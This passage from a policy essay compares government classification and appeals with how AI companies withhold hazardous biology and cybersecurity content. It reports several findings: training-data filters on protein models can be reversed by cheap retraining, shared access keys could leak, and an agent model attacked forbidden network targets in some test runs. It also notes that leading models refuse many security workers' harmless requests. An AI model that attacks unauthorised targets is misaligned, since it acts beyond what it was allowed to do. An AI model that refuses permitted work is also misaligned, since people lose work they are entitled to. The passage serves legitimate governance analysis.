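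Secrecy could have made matters worse if it had slowed that correction. A hospital that believes no antitoxin works may not try one, and news of an untreatable toxin might attract people who want to do harm. One remedy would be to set an end date for the secrecy, as government classifiers do. In 2012 the board had suggested that researchers could withhold a finding until effective treatments were available. Under that rule, the sequence could be released once a test showed that an antitoxin worked well enough. But an outside laboratory would need access to the toxin or its gene to run an independent test.

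### Five levels for biological data

In both cases the argument began when a paper was nearly ready to print. The board complained about this in 2012 and said researchers should identify such problems early in a project. Under the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in February 2026, scientists would choose a level before collecting data.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
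|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users, with a record of downloads |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use |
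| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, as well as the controls above |

The top two levels would use trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where scientists can run programs on the data but take away only checked results. OpenSAFELY does this with patient records in England. This approach might solve the problem that the group in Geneva could not solve, since nobody has to send secrets to hundreds of laboratories. But it works better for training a model than for reading a paper, because a scientist who reads a sensitive method will remember it.

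Bloomfield and colleagues would also restrict any model trained on highly hazardous data, by barring researchers from taking away its weights. Derivative classification treats a memo that draws on a secret source in roughly the same way, except that their restriction would cover the whole model.

The scheme would apply only to new data, and it would cover private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Lead researchers would choose the level using rules from an independent Pathogen Data Board, and a committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline. Researchers could appeal. During a significant outbreak, the government would lift the restrictions on data about the virus responsible.

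Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the proposal's senior author, was asked on a podcast whether 99% of data would stay open, and called that "a pretty good guess" (The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*). Pannu added that there are no figures to support the estimate because nobody tracks such datasets, and thought that the top two levels might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer.

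A count from one large protein database suggests that the guess is reasonable. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that proteins from human-infecting viruses made up 0.11% of the entries available for training. All viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8%. The share covered by the proposal's lowest restricted level, which includes viruses of complex organisms, would fall between the two. But the count includes only old protein sequences, while the proposal covers many kinds of new data.

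### Objections to the levels

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). However, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considers it infeasible to identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model can't make dangerous predictions but can still make related useful ones. Its example is a model that can't predict what makes a virus more harmful but can still confirm that a virus used to carry a vaccine is safe. Both abilities probably come from the same data. On this view, the main option is to remove large blocks of data, which portion marking is supposed to avoid.

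Access controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an admirer of the proposal, points out that much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. The exception for outbreaks would have required a panel to act in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Scientists shared the virus's genome openly on January 10, and vaccine designers were using the data within weeks. As with H5N1, health researchers most wanted the data when officials had the least time to decide who should see it.

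Restricting access may also hurt scientists' careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post on the same blog, says that university promotion committees reward openly released software and may give no credit for a release with controlled access. The post makes this point about AI tools, but it would probably apply to data as well.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier research rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would produce, because the phrase is too vague to apply consistently, but their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They say the Pathogen Data Board should replace it with exact lists of virus families, data types and quantities, and until it does, two committees could easily give the same dataset different levels.

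### Models trained without viruses

Some developers have already left viruses out of their training data. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the team behind Evo 2, a model trained on over 128,000 genomes, excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, said its performance on the excluded viruses was effectively random. ESM3's developers withheld viral data from the released model but also trained a version that included it, so the exclusion probably explains the released model's weaker results on viruses.

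Each developer decides alone which data to exclude. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance, so developers make their best guess. The team behind *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, kept human viruses in its training data and judged the risk to be low, partly because human viruses made up only 0.2% of the viruses. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes LucaVirus, another model built specifically for virology. If one company excludes public data, others can still train on it.

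Maiwald and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether exclusion lasts. Maiwald also helped write the data-level proposal. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models filled in hidden parts of a protein. In another, they predicted how mutations would affect proteins, and the researchers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements.

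Excluding viruses from the training data reduced the gains from larger models on viral proteins but not on other proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with full training data but by only 0.071 without viruses. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. In the largest model, however, retroviruses were the only viral family with a clear drop on the mutation test. Results for the family that includes influenza hardly changed, so this kind of filter would have done little about the virus that worried the board in 2011.

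Narrow exclusion also worked surprisingly well. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives took out 42 times as many entries as removing only those from human-infecting viruses, but in models with 650 million weights it increased the error on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. The smaller cut therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the effect. This is the best evidence so far that fine-grained restrictions on biological data could work. It only partly answers the National Academies' objection, because the researchers separated one group of viruses from another rather than harmful predictions from helpful ones about the same virus.

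Retraining reversed the effect. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on the missing viral proteins, it caught up after 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, costing $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less to restore. These figures exclude the work of collecting the sequences, though most of the sequences are already public.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable text could also undo O'Brien and colleagues' text filtering for less than $100 in computing. The text was the expensive part. Computing is cheap in both cases, so the protection depends on how hard the missing data is to get. This supports controlling data at its source, but the proposed levels would leave existing sequences where they are. The levels could do more to control the laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, which are expensive to produce.

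Training on permitted data can also restore part of the lost ability. When the researchers gave a filtered model extra training on measurements of non-viral proteins only, it closed between a third and two-thirds of its performance gap with the original unfiltered model on viral mutations, depending on the test. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed better.

These results come from one model design, with a single training run for each version. The tests also measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the risk of harm from that skill.

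In their own paper, the researchers published their results and described their methods but withheld the models, the excluded data and the code for retraining. Every sequence came from a public source, so a capable reader could probably rebuild what is missing.

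## Who would set the markings, and who could read what is withheld?

At present, an AI company would write the rules for withholding a passage, run the software that applies them and choose which customers could read the full answer. The leading developers already have rough counterparts to the government's classification guides, derivative classifiers and cleared readers, but they seem to have nothing like the government's appeals panel or expiry dates. The government could not easily take over this work, because it can generally classify only information it owns, produces or controls. A law that forced companies to withhold other text would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

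| In government | Nearest counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Original classification authority | Staff who write the safety policy |
| Security classification guide | The written policy, such as the constitution for Anthropic's classifiers |
| Derivative classifier | Software that applies the policy to each answer |
| Cleared reader with a need to know | Customer in a trusted access programme |
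| Employee who challenges a marking | User who complains to customer support |
| Appeals panel | None |
| ISOO inspector | Outside safety testers |
| Declassification date | None |

The first match is loose because a chatbot's refusal doesn't identify who made the decision, as a classified memo does. OpenAI publishes a risk rating for each model, such as "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity, but this is closer to an overall marking than a portion marking. The Next Web objected that the framework behind these ratings "does not govern who gets the keys".

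In both systems, a few people make rules that govern many more decisions. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites 58,501 original classification decisions in fiscal 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for each original decision. The ratio would be far higher at an AI company, so a mistake in the policy would affect more decisions.

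### Challenging a marking

Suppose an analyst at Cape Morrow thinks the generator's failure rate is harmless and paragraph 2 should be (U). Under the Obama administration's order, people with authorised access should challenge any marking they believe is too high or too low. eCFR's *Title 32* requires the analyst to write to an official with classification authority, but the analyst need only ask why the information is classified at that level. The agency may not retaliate, and it should reply within 60 days or give a later date for its reply. After 120 days without a reply, the analyst can take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Paragraph 2 stays (C) until someone decides otherwise.

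A historian with no clearance has to use a slower procedure called mandatory declassification review. The agency has a year to decide and another 180 days to handle an internal appeal. If it refuses, or misses either deadline, the historian can also go to ISCAP.

The National Security Advisor's staff, the National Archives and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies each have a member on the panel, as do the Justice, State and Defense departments. The CIA can send a voting member when a case involves its own information. Only the President can overturn a decision to declassify.

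In fiscal 2024, according to ISOO, the panel decided 14 appeals from requesters:

| Decision | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 | 140 |
| Released in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept secret | 7 | 38 |

Documents released in full or in part made up 91% of the pages. Age may explain some of this, as with earlier release figures, since the released papers include some on American involvement in Laos in 1961 that an agency had previously withheld in full.

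The panel also ruled on one challenge from inside the government, by someone at the National Security Agency. It upheld the agency's classification decision but told the agency to mark the information in smaller portions. An appeal can therefore reduce how much text is marked classified even when the panel upholds the classification.

The weakness of this system is that it is slow. About 1,200 appeals were waiting at the end of fiscal 2024. During the year the panel decided 14, closed 44 for other reasons and received 34 new ones, so the queue shrank by 24. At that rate, clearing it would take about 50 years. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) adds that the panel doesn't take appeals in order of arrival, so people have little idea when their turn will come.

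ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes more than half of the queue to agencies that missed their deadlines. Under new procedures from August 2026, the panel can send such cases back to the agency, which then has another year for an initial decision or 180 days for an appeal. This may produce answers sooner than waiting for the panel, but it gives extra time to agencies that were already late. A more promising change is that ISOO now requires agencies to update their classification guides to match the panel's rulings, so one successful appeal could correct the same mistake in many documents.

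### What a wrongly refused user can do

A person who gets a mistaken refusal from a chatbot has fewer formal rights than the historian but more practical options. The user can reword the question, accept an answer from a weaker model, apply for trusted access or try another company. The historian can't go elsewhere if only one agency holds the memo. But switching companies helps less when they all restrict the same subjects. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security workers were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

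Approved users can still get refusals. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* advises them to check that they are using the approved account and model, then send customer support the exact message, the time and a brief redacted description of the task. It gives no deadline for a reply and mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

An appeals panel for individual answers would be overwhelmed. If a company handled a billion exchanges a day and its classifier flagged 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's trial, there would be 500,000 flags a day, whereas ISCAP decided 14 appeals in a year. A panel for AI would have to choose a few representative complaints and make rulings that changed the policy or the classifier for every similar question. It would also need the company to keep the question and whatever the model had written, which could conflict with users' privacy.

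Harper suggests paying government employees who successfully challenge a classification decision, and AI companies could adapt the idea. Anthropic has offered rewards for getting harmful answers past its classifiers, but no leading developer seems to offer rewards for finding harmless passages that its software withholds. A company that rewarded people for reporting both kinds of mistake would be more likely to find them.

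### When a secret expires

The order forbids agencies to keep information classified indefinitely. Records with permanent historical value normally lose their classification on December 31 of the 25th year after they were written, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. A memo written at Cape Morrow in 2026 would reach that date in 2051, if no earlier date applied.

The nine exemptions include one for information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. An agency must notify ISCAP at least a year in advance, describe the information and explain why it should stay secret, and the panel can refuse. Exempt records become public after 50 years at the latest, except for a few kinds that can stay secret for 75 years or, with the panel's approval, longer. Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date.

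AI companies revise their safeguards, but they don't seem to give a restricted passage an end date. In cybersecurity, they could often tie the end of a restriction to an event, such as the release of a fix. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a serious flaw that one of its models found in Chrome and that Google has since fixed. A paragraph explaining how to exploit the flaw is much less dangerous once most people have installed the fix, so its marking could end, say, 90 days after the fix is released unless someone renews it.

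Biology has fewer events like this. A new vaccine might make a passage safer, while cheaper laboratory equipment might make it more dangerous. With a fixed date, someone would at least have to review it. If a filter kept the passage out of a model's answers, the company can restore it by changing the filter, but if the company left it out of the training data, a change of policy will mostly affect the next model.

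### Who qualifies for trusted access

OpenAI publishes terms for trusted access in biology and cybersecurity. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and show that its research fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics, public-health work and supervised teaching. A vaccine institute studying Harrow fever would have a good chance of qualifying, but a retired vet writing a history of the outbreak probably wouldn't qualify, because the programme is for organisations.

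Successful applicants must also watch their own staff. The terms require a way to report misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access at its "sole discretion".

This programme covers OpenAI's mainline models. GPT-Rosalind, the company's separate model for advanced biology, has its own application process. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers the model free for work such as disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

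The cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, is open to approved individuals as well as organisations and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models with fewer safeguards, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained to find flaws and prove that an attack would work. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal statements from applicants. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

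The contract contains something close to a need-to-know rule. OpenAI lets a customer share access only with staff who have a "valid need" for it, and forbids passing the capabilities to outsiders without written consent. However, OpenAI approves only a type of work, so once the vaccine institute is in the programme, nobody decides whether a particular researcher needs paragraph 4 of a particular answer. A government employee who leaks a secret can go to prison, whereas OpenAI's terms provide for suspension, claims for compensation and whatever other remedies the law allows.

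OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that vetting is imperfect, saying its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Someone could steal an approved user's account, or an honest user's AI agent could do something it isn't authorized to do. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a test for the second problem. The model gets a difficult assignment in a network that also contains easy targets it has no permission to attack. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for the previous model. With the instructions, it attacked none.

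Access to GPT-6 Cyber began with a select group of Daybreak Red customers, whose software must normally connect from approved networks. Riley also reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and that Anthropic reorganised its cybersecurity programme into three tiers in October 2026. All three companies therefore distinguish between readers by granting access to models and kinds of work. None of the programmes seems to release individual passages.

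### One model for everyone, or one for each tier

A company can offer readers different levels of access in at least three ways. It can give everyone the same model and turn off the output filters for some accounts, train a separate model for each level, or train one model to behave differently when it receives proof of permission.

OpenAI uses the first two. Its own test of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack, shows how much they differ:

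| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse them. If a developer lifted a passage filter for vetted users, the model might still refuse to write the passage. Daybreak Blue is meant for less sensitive work, so the test doesn't show that it is useless.

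Separate models also have drawbacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. The number of models could also grow quickly. A company with five restricted subjects and three levels of access to each would need 3⁵ = 243 models to offer every combination.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the third method in *SudoLM*. They gave authorised users a secret string of text, called a SUDO key, and trained the model to answer restricted questions only when the key was present. The training used pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid:

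| Prompt | Preferred answer | Answer to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted question with the key | Full answer | Refusal |
| Restricted question without the key | Refusal | Full answer |

The model learned to control access to medical knowledge in this way while keeping most of its general ability. The published method switches between answering and refusing. A company could go further and train the model to leave out just one passage when the key is missing, much like a safe completion.

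If a thousand researchers share one key, a single leak gives everyone access to the withheld material, and the company has to retrain the model to recognise a new key. The company could instead keep the key on its own servers and add it to a request after checking the account. But, as with tagged training text, the weights would still contain the knowledge, and a clever prompt could bring it out. Using separate models is safer in this respect only if the public model never learned the material or no longer contains it.

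### Text the government doesn't own

The government can classify the Cape Morrow memo because the government wrote it. The article on the livestock virus belongs to its authors or their journal. If the authors worked without government funding or control, no official could mark two of its paragraphs (S) under the executive order, however dangerous the paragraphs were. The order's ban on classifying basic research can also prevent officials from classifying work that the government does control.

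Text that is already public raises a further problem. A leak does not end classification, so officials must keep treating the leaked information as secret even when anyone can read it online. But the government can reclassify information it has properly released only under strict conditions. The agency head must find that doing so would prevent significant damage, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing attention to it. For a document on the internet, officials must consider how many people have opened it and whether anyone has copied or publicised it.

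Much of a training corpus would fail that test because it comes from web pages that anyone could have copied. A developer can still leave such a page out of training or decline to repeat it, but doing so would not make the information secret.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership rule. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of who produced it. The Energy Department has long read the definition to include ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, a doctrine critics call "born secret". On that reading, a chatbot that derived part of a bomb design from public physics papers might produce Restricted Data that no official had seen. No court seems to have ruled on such a case.

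### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tested its power over private writers in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print it. The Energy Department said the article contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court to block publication.

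The government objected only to the technical passages and offered to let the magazine publish the rest. The magazine refused because Morland wanted to show that the supposed secret was not really secret. In March, Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the Restricted Data in the article. Warren saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. He weighed this against the chance, however small, that publication would help another country build a hydrogen bomb.

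This was close to compulsory portion marking of a private document, and it failed within six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, wrote a letter containing similar information, and a newspaper in Madison printed it in September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in full in its November issue. The case settled very little about the law because the appeals court never ruled, but it shows that withholding a key detail does limited good when other people can work it out and publish it.

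### Can the government make a company withhold text?

A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to prove a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The same objection would probably apply to an official list of scientific paragraphs that chatbots were forbidden to repeat. Restricting most hazardous paragraphs would be hard to defend under that test, because someone would still need materials, skill and time to turn the text into a weapon.

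A licensing system for whole models may face fewer legal obstacles. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow the government to require approval before release, as it does for drugs and aircraft, if Congress passed a law and developers had fair procedures. They believe the First Amendment probably protects algorithms and the text that people produce with a model, but not the weights. Parts of this are unsettled. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded a federal court that the source code of an encryption program was speech, but the litigation ended without a precedent that binds other courts. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could restrict a model more easily than a paragraph, whereas portion marking is meant to restrict individual paragraphs so that the rest of a document can be shared.

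The government can also punish some teaching after the fact. Federal law makes it a crime to explain how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student plans one. Because the crime depends on what people intend or know, the law gives a developer little help in deciding which paragraphs to mark.

None of this stops a company from limiting its own product, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private developers. Scientists also withheld their own work before any law covered atomic secrets. Mark and Scher recount that physicists led by Leo Szilard held back several papers from 1940 onwards. One reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the result may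 have mattered a great deal, partly because it was not yet public.

Private companies are free to withhold passages, but the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Anthropic's work with the Energy Department on its nuclear classifier was a voluntary partnership, which is very different from coercion. If an agency threatened to penalize a company unless it withheld certain lawful passages, users or the company could argue that the government was censoring them indirectly.

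A voluntary system also leaves users without the protection of the rules that bind officials. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies, and no executive order forbids them to withhold a passage because it is embarrassing or would help a competitor.

### What state laws make companies publish

State laws give the public some information about these restrictions, but not much. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new one. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could meet these requirements by disclosing that it restricts biology questions, without saying which passages it withholds, how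 often it refuses harmless requests or how many people it turns away from trusted access.

The law does include something like portion marking for the companies' own documents. A developer may black out parts of them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If a similar rule applied to a model's answers, the notice in place of paragraph 4 would have to include a reason, and a reviewer could later read the original paragraph.

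New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Those auditors would be the closest equivalent to ISOO's inspectors. But because the laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, the auditors will probably look for safeguards that are too weak and pay little attention to harmless text that a company withholds.
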